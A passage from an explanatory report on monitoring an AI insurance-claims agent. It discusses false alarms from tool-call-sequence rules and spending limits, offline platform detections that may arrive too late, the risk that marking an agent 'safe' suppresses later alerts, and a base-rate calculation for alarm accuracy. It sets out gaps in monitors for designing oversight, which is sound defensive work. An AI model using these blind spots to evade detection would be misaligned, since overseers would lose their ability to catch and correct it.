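False alarms add to that work. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. But the claims agent looks up policies and then requests payments all day, so a rule based on that example could go off hundreds of times. A payment request with no policy lookup before it would be a better warning sign for this agent. Legitimate activity can also trigger spending limits. If a hard frost burst enough pipes to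 triple the number of claims, the agent would reach its limit of 1,000 calls an hour, and honest claimants would have to wait until someone raised the limit.

Platforms also supply alerts. Microsoft learns what is normal for an agent and flags changes such as a spike in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar resources. These detections are all "offline", meaning they run after the event, so they might come too late for a loop that lasts less than an hour. When staff respond to an alert, marking the agent "safe" tells the system not to flag similar activity again, so an employee who chooses it in a hurry could suppress a later alert about a real problem. Dismissing the risk instead lets the system keep flagging such activity.

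Even an accurate alarm will mostly flag correct decisions when errors are rare. Suppose an alarm flags 95 percent of wrong decisions and 2 percent of correct ones. With two wrong decisions a day, it would flag about two of them and 40 correct ones, so only about two of the 42 alarms would be real. If the alarm blocked payments automatically, about 40 honest claims a day could be held up. It would work much better for choosing which claims the handlers review, since all 42 would take up less than half of their 100 daily reviews.
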